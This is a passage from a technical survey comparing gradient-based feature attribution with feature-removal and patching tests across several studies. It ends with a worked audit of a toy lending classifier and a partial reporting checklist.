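In 2017, Ancona and colleagues tested how well each method's scores predict the effect of removing a group of features. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of a given size, added up the scores in each group, and set the group's features to zero. They then correlated those sums with the resulting changes in output and averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs. Group sizes ranged from one feature to about 80% of all features.

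Scores from removing one feature at a time perfectly predict the effect of removing any single feature, by definition. In every experiment, their correlation with the effect of removing a group of features fell steadily as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and similar methods for capturing the joint effects of many features. In an image of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, while single removal did not. Deleting pixels in the order ranked by single removal changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. Each pixel in the empty space may matter little alone, although deleting many of them lowers the classifier's output.

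On one small digit network, the gradient times the input matched the effect of removing single pixels more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. This suggests that the network's slopes changed little between zero and the actual pixel values. On Inception-v3, a much larger image network, all the gradient-based methods tested poorly predicted whether removal would raise or lower the score. These results don't cover the plain gradient.

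### Disagreement as data scientists see it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them (24) thought that the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

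| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings of a chosen set of features |
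| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order |

One study compared four gradient methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients) with LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants using seven features, and the models predicted whether a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS would rate each defendant as high risk. For a neural network trained on this task, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants.

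The gradient methods fell into the same two groups for every type of model they were applied to. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but agreement between the two groups was consistently weaker. Gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by the feature's displacement and the other two methods do not, so much of the disagreement resembles the earlier investment example, which involved no curvature.

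Some of the agreement figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement would occur by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven features and treated agreement below 75% as a real disagreement. But two random lists of five features out of seven always share at least three, and their average agreement is 71%. Rank agreement is more informative here because random lists would match at only 14% of positions on average.

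Disagreement was greater for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text, rank agreement was below 10% for most pairs of methods, although chance would give only about 2%. The average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273 for LIME and 0.113 for KernelSHAP. For photographs, the study couldn't compare gradients with removal, because the gradient methods scored single pixels while LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

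Krishna and colleagues then studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 researchers and data scientists five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, all selected because they disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. The reasons fell into three main groups:

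- one method was better in itself, for example because its theory was stronger or its paper was newer (33%);
- one explanation matched their intuition (32%);
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23%).

One participant came close to identifying the real difference, writing, "I have no reason to believe the gradient holds anywhere other than very locally." The question asked participants which explanation they would rely on without stating a purpose, so KernelSHAP's popularity is not evidence that it was right. Fourteen participants said they met conflicts between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide.

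### When the true contributions are known

Comparing two methods can't show which of them is wrong. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, therefore trained networks on simulated data in which they knew each feature's effect. The target was a sum of separate terms plus noise:

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + noise,

where g sets the shape of the effect and each β sets its strength. The true contribution of feature j is βⱼg(xⱼ). Removing the feature from the noise-free formula changes the result by βⱼg(xⱼ) − βⱼg(r), where r is the replacement value. The last term is the same for every example, so a method that correlates with the true contribution correlates equally well with the true removal effect.

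Koenen and Wright measured this correlation across 1,000 test examples for each feature, and repeated the simulation 200 times. The plain gradient's correlation varied widely around zero for continuous features and was often strongly negative for yes-or-no features. They attribute the negative correlations to unusual behaviour of the network around the values 0 and 1. Integrated gradients correlated strongly with the true contributions when the reference was the feature's mean, as did methods based on Shapley values.

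For a linear effect, the gradient can't show which examples had the larger contribution, because it is constant. If the target contains the term 2x, the gradient is 2 whether x is 0.1 or 3, but the contribution is 0.2 in the first case and 6 in the second.

The gradient did far better at identifying which features matter at all. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the target, and Koenen and Wright checked how many of those 10 each method placed in its top 10 for each example. Random choices would get half of them right. The plain gradient separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical features, even when the network had little training data. For non-linear effects, a method based on Shapley values did better with large training sets. Integrated gradients with a single reference was weaker, because an important feature scores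 close to zero whenever its value is near the reference.

These conditions suit the gradient. The continuous features all had a similar spread, so differences in units couldn't distort the ranking. The features were uncorrelated and did not interact, so none were redundant. Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mostly because they use different reference values, and that the methods' quality matters less. This conclusion is convincing for their simulations, but they did not test it on data where one feature can substitute for another.

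### Masking the steepest positions in DNA

Some studies test agreement indirectly, by checking whether removing the features with large gradients does a lot of damage. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *AttnGen*, trained a network to tell human DNA from that of a worm, using sequences of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The network converts each letter into a list of 128 numbers. They ranked positions by the size of the gradient with respect to those numbers, then masked the highest-ranked positions in 3,000 sequences without retraining:

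| Positions masked | Accuracy | Points lost per extra position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | |
| 1 | 95.2% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 88.4% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 82.4% | 1.2 |
| 25 | 77.7% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 72.2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 60.1% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 50.0% | 0.1 |

Masking 5% of the positions caused a drop of 14.5 percentage points. The first few positions masked each caused a much larger drop than later ones, as expected if the gradient ranks the most influential positions first.

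*AttnGen* concludes that masking important positions does more harm than masking random or low-gradient ones, but it gives no accuracy figures for either control. (The 95.88% figure for "random masking" is for a different network, trained with random positions masked.) The random control matters because each of the network's filters reads eight neighbouring letters, so one mask can disturb up to eight overlapping windows. Ten scattered masks might therefore do considerable damage wherever they fall. The result is compatible with good agreement between gradient and removal, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss is due to the ranking.

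### A near tie after retraining

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares five methods on two tabular datasets, one for predicting income and the other for predicting credit card default. It uses ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features and retrains the model. Katakam averaged each method's scores over the training data to get one ranking per method, replaced up to half of the features with their means, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means that the retrained model lost more accuracy without the top-ranked features.

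The areas ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 for income and from 0.374 to 0.383 for credit. Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features. The differences look larger when measured against what removal could have cost. With no loss of accuracy at all, the areas would have been about 0.408 and 0.387. Dividing each shortfall by the width of the curve, which is 0.5, gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

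| Method | Average loss, income | Average loss, credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| LIME | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SHAP | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| AGOP-IxG | 1.4 | 1.7 |

(AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the model's output varies most across the training data.)

On the credit data, removing the features that LIME ranked highest reduced accuracy more than three times as much as removing those that gradient times input ranked highest. On the income data, the two reductions were almost equal. The absolute losses were small throughout, and the study did not compare the methods with a random ranking, so a near tie could also mean that the test barely distinguishes good rankings from bad ones. On the income data, accuracy rose slightly at first for four of the five methods. Katakam suggests that the retrained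 model switched to correlated features. The study did not test the plain gradient.

The methods differed more clearly on single predictions in simulated data. When the true rule was linear, the average rank correlation with the known contributions was 0.52 for gradient times input and 0.64 for SHAP. The network had learned a less regular function than the rule that generated the data, so its local slopes reflected that rule poorly. SHAP also had higher correlations than gradient times input on two non-linear tasks (0.51 versus 0.40, and 0.47 versus 0.43). This is more surprising because the known contributions in those tasks were themselves gradients of the true rule multiplied by displacements.

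### Removal methods also disagree with each other

A gradient ranking can't match every removal ranking if they differ from one another. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) measured how much removal rankings differ in networks that make predictions from databases of several linked tables. The four databases covered clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events, and had between 21 and 140 columns. Each supplied one classification task and one regression task (predicting a quantity).

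The study compared removing one column at a time with two ways of estimating Shapley values, all using the same replacement values. A fourth method, mask learning, searches for a small set of columns sufficient to preserve the predictions. In regression, single removal and the Shapley estimates produced very similar rankings, but mask learning often differed. In classification, agreement among all the methods was clearly lower.

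Levi-Yosefi and colleagues did not establish why classification differs. For classification, they measured changes in probability, so saturation could be part of the reason. Where the rankings agree, they recommend single removal, which typically ran about nine times as fast as the quicker Shapley estimate.

The study tested no gradient methods, on the grounds that categories, dates and text do not vary continuously. That is true of the raw columns, but the networks convert them into lists of numbers, as the DNA classifier does with its letters. Mask learning already uses derivatives with respect to a blend of those numbers, so a comparison with gradient methods seems possible.

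### Estimating interventions inside a network

The same disagreement arises for a network's internal parts. A part's activation is the number or list of numbers it computes for a given input, and the rest of the network uses that activation as an input. Researchers can therefore measure how sensitive the output is to an activation, or how the output changes when they replace it.

Activation patching makes the replacement. Suppose a language model reads "City: Barcelona, Country:" and predicts "Spain". A researcher also runs it on the same text with "Beijing", records the activation of one part, and inserts that activation into the Barcelona run. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the part carried information about the city. With a as the original activation, a′ as the inserted one and M as the output of interest, the effect is

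M(a′) − M(a).

Each part needs its own run of the model. *AtP* gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which has about 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

(a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a.

This estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between the original value and a replacement value taken from another text. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of replacing each part.

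*AtP* compared the estimates with true effects in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important parts with less computation than any other fast method in the comparison. Researchers usually test the highest-ranked parts directly, so they quickly find those whose gradient estimates are too high. The more serious errors are false negatives, important parts whose estimates are so low that nobody tests them.

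Many of the false negatives came from saturated attention, which *AtP* corrects by recomputing the attention weights. Others came from cancellation, which happens when a part's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. A gradient that overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11% then gives an estimated total of about 0, and the part seems irrelevant.

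To reduce this problem, *AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, so a chance cancellation is less likely to hide a part of the model. Of the neurons this kept from being missed, one had a direct effect about 5 times as large as its total effect, and another about 12 times. Cancellation depends heavily on the text, so the correction helps less when researchers average over many texts.

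### A correction for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network, after the patched part. Let δ be the change in activation, a′ − a. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ δ × ∂M/∂a + ½δ² × ∂²M/∂a².

For a part with many activations, a matrix of second derivatives replaces ∂²M/∂a². In the earlier example of a², the correction adds 9 to the gradient's prediction of −18, which gives the true change of −9.

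Dividing the size of the added term by the size of the gradient's estimate gives a reliability score. A score near or above 1 means the gradient's estimate could be badly wrong. Here the score is 0.5. Researchers can compute the score for each part and correct only the parts with high scores. Correcting one part takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass.

A single correction doesn't fully repair saturation. Take the earlier saturated term, 1 − exp(−5a), with a moving from 1 to 0:

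| Estimate | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.034 |
| Gradient with one correction | −0.118 |
| Five smaller steps, each with a correction | −0.867 |
| True change | −0.993 |

The reliability score of 2.5 correctly flags the problem, but one correction recovers only 12% of the true change. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the replacement into several steps and apply the correction at each one. For smooth outputs, their upper bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps. Like integrated gradients, this method samples slopes along the path, but it also uses the curvature at each point.

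A curvature correction has to cover the whole path from the part to the output. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole path was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the part alone, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using only the part's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction. The need to cover the whole path also limits the attention repair in *AtP*, which still relies on the gradient for everything after the attention weights.

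Zhang and Wang tested models with up to 9 billion parameters. With five steps, their method reduced the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In their hardest setting among the smaller models, it was more accurate than integrated gradients with less than a third of the computation. The correction applies to one part at a time, so it can't reveal parts that matter only when removed together.

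### Weight gradients in small transformers

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradients with removal in small transformers that learned either to reverse or to sort a list of whole numbers. Each network had 20 parts: four attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of four layers. Ye trained the networks on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven.

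Unlike the gradient in attribution patching, Ye's gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a part's weights and does not account for how far removal changes the part's activation. For removal, Ye replaced a part's output with its mean or with zero and recorded the drop in the share of lists the network got completely right.

| Task | Networks | Rank correlation, mean replacement | Rank correlation, zero replacement |
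|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The size of the disagreement depended heavily on the task but little on the replacement value. On sorting, the gradient tended to overrate attention heads in the second layer and underrate those in the last. Second-layer heads had gradients 3.3 times as large on average as last-layer heads, so part of the mismatch may come from a difference in scale between layers, similar to the problem with units.

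Redundancy also explains some of the disagreement. In the sorting networks, removing one overrated part lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* does not state how many parts each joint removal covered. The sorting networks had 3.5 overrated attention heads each on average. If the joint removals covered that many parts, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

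Single removal was not a reliable standard for judging the gradient here. Ye also removed the two most overrated parts of each network together and, in a separate test, the two most underrated. On reversal, removing the underrated pair caused the larger drop, 36.4 points against 10.1. On sorting, removing the overrated pair caused the larger drop, 25.4 points against 13.9, although the results varied widely between networks. The gradient had ranked the parts in that overrated pair highly, and removing them one at a time had not shown their joint importance.

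### What predicts agreement

Gradient sensitivity and feature removal agree best when the model is close to linear over the distance that removal covers and the gradient method accounts for that distance, as with Ancona and colleagues' text model. In the COMPAS study, the gradient methods split according to whether they multiplied by the input. Zhang and Wang's reliability score tests for near-linearity directly, because it is small when curvature adds little to the gradient's estimate.

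How much the two methods disagree depends as much on the question being asked as on the model. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, plain gradients were nearly useless for finding which examples a feature contributed to most, but very good at finding which features mattered at all. The methods may also disagree less when the classifier uses a small set of meaningful features, as seemed to happen in the integer-series study when the classifiers trained directly on ten named features.

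Gradients and single removal can both miss a redundant feature, so a feature that both rank low may still be important. In Ye's sorting networks, redundancy instead made the two rankings differ, because the weight gradients stayed large for parts that seemed dispensable when removed one at a time.

Agreement can vary widely between networks with the same design and training target. Ye's ten sorting networks differed only in their random seed, yet their rank correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. A correlation measured on one trained model may therefore not hold for another, even on the same task.

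## How should someone explaining a classifier use the two together?

An analyst can use gradients, which are cheap to compute, to decide which features need a closer look, and removal to check them, provided that features with small gradients also get tested. One procedure is:

1. Write down the question: what would change this decision, what it rested on, or what the model relies on overall.
2. Put the features on comparable scales and use the margin as the output.
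3. Compute each feature's gradient and multiply it by a realistic displacement.
4. Move every feature by several larger steps, including features with a gradient of zero.
5. Remove each feature alone, under at least two replacement rules.
6. Remove related features together.
7. Repeat anything that involves chance with different random seeds.
8. Report how many decisions flipped as well as any drop in accuracy.

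### Which tests answer which question

| Question | Main test | Supporting test |
|---|---|---|
| What would change this decision? | Margin divided by gradient, confirmed with larger steps | Changes to several features at once |
| What did this decision rest on? | Removal of single features and groups, with the alternative value stated | Intermediate steps, to find where the decision flips |
| What does the model rely on overall? | Shuffling of single features and groups across the dataset | Flip rate, especially among close decisions |

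The answers can differ for the same feature. Suppose a lender's classifier ignores differences in income above £1,000 a month, and every applicant earns more than that. Shuffling income among them changes no decisions, so income has no importance over the dataset. But the classifier might still decline any of them if they had no income at all.

Close decisions are worth checking separately, because a feature that matters only near the decision boundary can have a small average effect. When Robinson and colleagues tested whether simple models could reproduce their classifiers' decisions, they reported agreement separately for the 5%, 10% and 20% of examples with the smallest margins. They warn that a simple model can predict the true labels well and still fail to match the classifier near its boundary.

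### Choices that affect the result

A realistic displacement is the distance to another value that the feature could plausibly take, given the other features. The standard deviation is a reasonable default for a continuous feature. For a yes-or-no feature, the only realistic change is to the other value.

Moving a feature in five larger steps, for example to its 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, will usually get the input out of a flat region. These steps can miss a narrow spike, so a feature with a large gradient but no effect at any of the five values needs finer steps.

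A fixed value and a value drawn from the data make a useful pair of replacement rules, and Arun and colleagues use both at Pinterest. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reject ordinary shuffling because it makes the model extrapolate to unrealistic inputs. One of their alternatives replaces a feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that keeps the feature's relationships with the others. But like conditional permutation, this gives a score of zero to any feature with an exact duplicate. An analyst who wants to know what this model uses should therefore keep an unrestricted rule as well, and look further if the two results differ greatly.

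Formulas that link features are one guide to which features to shuffle together. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (Pagliaro and La Barbera, 2026) describes classifiers that separate gamma rays from other particles. The classifiers receive the brightness, width and length of each telescope image, along with a density computed from those three. Shuffling density alone produces records in which the density doesn't match the other three values, while shuffling all four columns as a block keeps them consistent.

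To explain one deployed classifier, an analyst only needs to repeat the test with new random draws. To make a claim about the data or the training method, the analyst also needs to train several models with different seeds. Robinson and colleagues used five seeds at each of three stages: the classifier, the second network that imitated it, and the importance scores. *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision* (2026) shows a simple way to report the results. It defines gradient, ablation and permutation scores separately, gives the standard deviation over repeated shuffles, and notes that the gradient score does not directly measure the effect on prediction error.

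A feature ranking can be consistent and still be wrong. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) studied a network that learns a weight, or gate, for each of seven features of brain recordings. The gates ranked the features consistently across training seeds, but their ranking was negatively correlated with the ranking from ablation. The feature whose removal did the most harm had the lowest or second-lowest weight. Removing either of the two features with the highest weights did about a tenth as much harm.

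*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports flips in a useful format. It tests a monitor that reads a language model's internal features and predicts whether the model needs to use a tool. For one model, removing the top 10 features flipped 4 of 10 decisions and changed the predicted probability by 0.431 on average. Removing the top 20 also flipped 4 decisions but changed the probability less, by 0.384 on average. Removing random features, a control that many removal studies lack, had a negligible effect. But ten decisions are too few to estimate the flip rate precisely, because 4 flips in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

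### What the tests cost

A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a backward pass during training typically takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Roughly half of that arithmetic computes the gradients of the network's weights, which are unnecessary for an explanation. A program that skips this half can compute the gradient for every input with about as much arithmetic as one more forward pass.

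The table gives the cost for 1,000 examples with 30 features. The last row assumes 50,000 training examples and 20 passes through them.

| Test | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the margin | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Five larger steps for each feature | 150,000 | 0 |
| Single removal with a fixed value | 30,000 | 0 |
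| Single removal with ten random draws | 300,000 | 0 |
| Removal of every pair with a fixed value | 435,000 | 0 |
| Retraining without each feature | 30 million | 30 million |

For a small model of tabular data, everything except retraining takes little compute, so there is little reason to skip removal tests on features with small gradients. But testing each of the 150,000 input values in one photograph takes 150,000 forward passes, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Grouping pixels into regions reduces the number of passes, but with very many features some screening is unavoidable.

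*AtP\** includes a check for effects that a gradient screen misses. It uses gradients to pick out the components with the largest estimated effects, then replaces random subsets of the rest and uses the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any remaining effects. This takes few subsets. If each remaining feature has an independent ½ chance of being in each subset, ten subsets have a 99.9% chance of including any given feature at least once and a 94% chance of including any given pair together at least once, so the check can also find some redundant pairs. It will fail if effects within a subset cancel, or if a feature's substitute passed the screen and so stayed in place.

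### Reading the four combinations

Gradient times displacement and the removal effect can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. No universal threshold separates high from low, but the margin is a sensible reference. The audit below counts a change as high if it is at least a fifth of the margin.

| | High removal effect | Low removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| High gradient | Likely causes: the feature matters for both small and large changes, or the replacement is unusual. Next test: a second replacement rule. | Likely causes: a ripple, a slope that soon levels off, or another feature that takes over. Next test: finer steps, then removal with related features. |
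| Low gradient | Likely causes: saturation, a threshold, or an unrealistic replacement. Next test: intermediate values, to find where the margin starts to fall. | Likely causes: irrelevance, redundancy, effects that cancel, or a feature already at its replacement value. Next test: removal with related features, then a different replacement value. |

Because redundant features can score low on both gradient sensitivity and feature removal, an analyst should call a feature irrelevant only after testing it together with the features that carry the same information, and only for the range of values tested.

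### A worked audit

A lender's classifier accepts an application if this score is positive:

f = 3·min(1, a) + 2·max(b, c) + 0.02·sin(200d) − 3.5.

Here a is monthly income in thousands of pounds, b and c are ratings between 0 and 1 from two credit agencies, and d is the time of the application, in days from noon. One applicant has a = 2, b = 1, c = 0.9 and d = 0. The score is 3 + 2 + 0 − 3.5 = 1.5, so the lender accepts with a margin of 1.5.

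To find what this decision rested on, the audit uses two sets of replacement values. One is all zeros, which stands for no income or the lowest possible rating. The other describes a typical applicant, who earns £1,500 a month, has a rating of 0.6 from each agency and applies at 2:24 pm (d = 0.1).

| Feature | Gradient | Predicted change at typical value | Actual change at typical value | Actual change at zero |
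|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3, declined |
| First rating (b) | 2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second rating (c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time (d) | 4 | +0.4 | +0.02 | None, already zero |
| Both ratings | | −0.8 | −0.8 | −2, declined |

Income has a gradient of zero because the classifier's score stops rising once income reaches £1,000 a month. The typical income is also above £1,000, so substituting it leaves the score unchanged. An analyst who used only the gradient and that replacement would wrongly dismiss income as irrelevant. Lowering income in larger steps shows where the score starts to fall. The score is still 1.5 at £1,000, but drops to 0.75 at £750, 0 at £500 and −1.5 with no income. The classifier therefore declines the application at £500 or below.

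The first rating has a gradient of 2, so setting it to zero would be expected to lower the score by 2. The score actually falls by 0.2, because the second rating determines it once the first drops below 0.9. The second rating has a gradient of zero, and removing it alone doesn't change the score. But if the first rating is already zero, the second has a gradient of 2, and removing it lowers the score from 1.3 to −0.5. Only the group test shows that the decision depended on having at least one good rating.

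Time has the largest gradient of any input. Its value is already zero, so setting it to zero tests nothing, and the audit needs to try other times of day. As the time changes, the score rises and falls with a period of about 45 minutes, but it never moves by more than 0.02.

Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives 3, 2, 0 and 0. This corrects the scores for income and time but doesn't reflect the second rating's role as a backup, because the first rating is larger all along the path. Shapley values with the same reference are 3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0. They give the second rating credit but don't show that either rating alone would have been enough.

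Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which flags doubtful gradient estimates, would also have missed some of these problems because it uses only the curvature at the actual input. The second derivative there is zero for both time and the first rating, so the score flags neither estimate, although both are badly wrong. It does flag income, whose gradient estimate is zero, but a single curvature correction leaves that estimate at zero. Larger steps are more reliable here.

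Repeating the audit with new seeds would give the same result, because the formula is fixed and the tests involve no random draws. A retrained model could give a different result, but the lender has to explain the model that made the decision. For example, if the retrained model used 2b in place of 2·max(b, c), this applicant's score would still be 1.5, but losing the first rating alone would flip the decision.

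### What to tell the applicant

A list of scores would not help this applicant much. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people interpret explanations, separates three things a person might want to know: which features had the biggest impact, whether a feature's current value raised or lowered the score, and what would happen if that value increased. These need separate answers. For example, income raised the applicant's score by 3 compared with no income, but earning more would not raise it further.

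Scores alone may also fall short under European law. In a 2025 case about an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an explanation of an automated decision must let the person affected understand and challenge it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, providing the algorithm would not meet this requirement, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might.

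For this applicant, the explanation could read:

> We accepted your application because of your monthly income of £2,000 and your credit ratings of 1.0 and 0.9. We would have declined it if your income had been about £500 or less with the same ratings, or if both ratings had been about 0.25 or lower with the same income. One good rating was enough, so a low rating from just one agency would not have changed the decision. A smaller fall in income combined with lower ratings could have changed it. The time of your application made no difference.

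The warning about combined changes is necessary. The lender accepts the applicant if only the income changes to £750, or if only the ratings change to 0.6. With both changes, the score is −0.05 and the lender declines.

The explanation gives ranges of alternative values instead of single ones. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) calls the ranges interval counterfactuals and the single values point counterfactuals. The larger steps in the audit provide evidence for the ranges that the gradient at the original input could not.

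The gradient is more useful for a declined applicant. Suppose someone has the same ratings but earns £400 a month, which gives a score of −0.3. The gradient for income is now 3, so the estimated increase needed for acceptance is 0.3/3 = 0.1, or £100. The gradient is constant up to £1,000, so this estimate is exact. The lender can say that an income just above £500 would have been enough, and that no improvement in the ratings would have helped, because the better one is already at its maximum.

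### Choose one method, average them or report both?

Some researchers would choose the one method that fits the question. Pagliaro and La Barbera argue for retraining without each feature, because this measures how much performance would suffer if the feature were unavailable. They consider one training run per feature practical for the ten or so features typical in their field. In preliminary results, removing image width lowered a random forest's quality score by 1.44 from 5.79, the largest drop for any feature. For a gradient-boosted model, removing width lowered the score by only 0.13, and a measure of distance mattered most. The results give a clear answer for each type of model but don't establish a general ranking of the features.

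Choosing the method that fits the question is the right starting point, but one method alone can't show what it misses. In the audit, the gradient is zero for both income and the second rating, so it can't distinguish a feature that can flip the decision alone from one that serves as a backup.

Averaging has more going for it than the conflict between the questions might suggest. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, consider quality measures based on squared error, such as how well the scores predict the effect of altering the input. They prove that

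error of the average = average error of the methods − average squared distance of the methods from their average.

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean of the two methods' squared errors. In the audit, the gradient predicts a loss of 0 from removing income, and removal gives the true loss of 3. Their average is 1.5, with a squared error of 2.25. The two methods' squared errors are 9 and 0, with a mean of 4.5. Averaging the methods therefore gives half their mean squared error, but it is worse than using removal alone.

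Decker and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the weights to suit a stated quality measure. The weights can favour a single method if it is best, but they must be fitted to a sample of tests. The team measured how much explanations of the image network VGG16 changed after small changes to the input. The change was 0.994 for the plain gradient, 0.596 for an unweighted average of seven methods and 0.424 with weights chosen for stability.

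Guided backpropagation, which alters the usual rules for computing gradients, was the best single method on that network, at 0.515. Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods that fail a basic sanity check, which requires an explanation to change when random weights replace the trained ones. An explanation can be stable because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so stability is a poor target by itself.

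Others average the scores for simplicity. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) puts explanation scores from three models on a common scale and averages them, and describes it as an advantage that strong disagreements in sign lower a feature's score. Robinson and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from relevance, but still average normalised saliency, SHAP and permutation scores to identify the dominant features near a decision boundary.

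The audit shows what this can lose. The table scales the sizes of the gradients and of the single-removal effects to add up to 100%, using zero as the replacement and the maximum effect of 0.02 for time:

| | Gradient share | Removal share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0% | 93% | 47% |
| First rating | 33% | 6% | 20% |
| Second rating | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Time | 67% | 1% | 34% |

Time ranks second, although it can't affect this decision. The average for income doesn't show that a small change in income has no effect and a large one flips the decision. The average also has no clear unit, so nobody can use it to work out what would happen if the applicant earned less.

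Decker and colleagues describe a variant that divides each average by the spread between methods, to give less weight to features on which the methods disagree. Here it would put the first rating at the top, time second and income third, because the methods disagree most about income. But the disagreement over income is one of the audit's most useful findings.

Agreement between methods can mislead too. The gradient, single removal and integrated gradients all give the second rating a score of zero, so averaging these scores would not reveal its role. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations for detecting disease in poultry from sound, warns that methods can also agree in scoring an irrelevant background noise as important.

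*GRANITE* (2026) proposes another option, dividing the data into regions where explanations agree. For this lender, an income of £1,000 a month would be a natural place to divide it. Below that income, gradient times income equals the effect of setting income to zero, but above it the two still disagree because setting income to zero moves the input into the lower region.

Reporting both results keeps information that averaging them would discard. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats contradictions as possible signs of interactions, sparse data or unstable behaviour. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) says that methods can measure different things, and criticises aggregation for assuming that consensus is always desirable. But it adds that complementary explanations must still give clinicians guidance they can use.

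It is reasonable to object to giving someone two conflicting charts, especially since many data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study had no principled way to choose when explanations conflicted. It is better to show analysts and reviewers both sets of results, each labelled with the question it answers, and to give the person affected one answer to the question they asked.

### A reporting checklist

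Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that a study should report alongside its scores. They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For the audit it would look like this:

| Item | Entry for the audit |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The formula above; the score for one accepted applicant |
| 2. Features and display | Four columns, with the two ratings also tested as a group; signed changes, not rescaled |
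| 3. Reference values | Zero, and a typical applicant |
| 4. Meaning of removal | Named features take their reference values; the others stay as they are |
| 5. Path or sampling | A straight line from zero for integrated gradients; no sampling |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Integrated gradients add up to the full change of 5; single removals add up to only 3.2 |
| 7. Approximation and seeds | Exact calculation; no random seeds |
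| 8. Sanity check | Not applicable to a hand-written formula; for a trained network, randomise the weights and compare |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | The gradient predicts no loss from removing income, but the true loss is 3; the gradient for time swings from 4 to −4 within 23 minutes |
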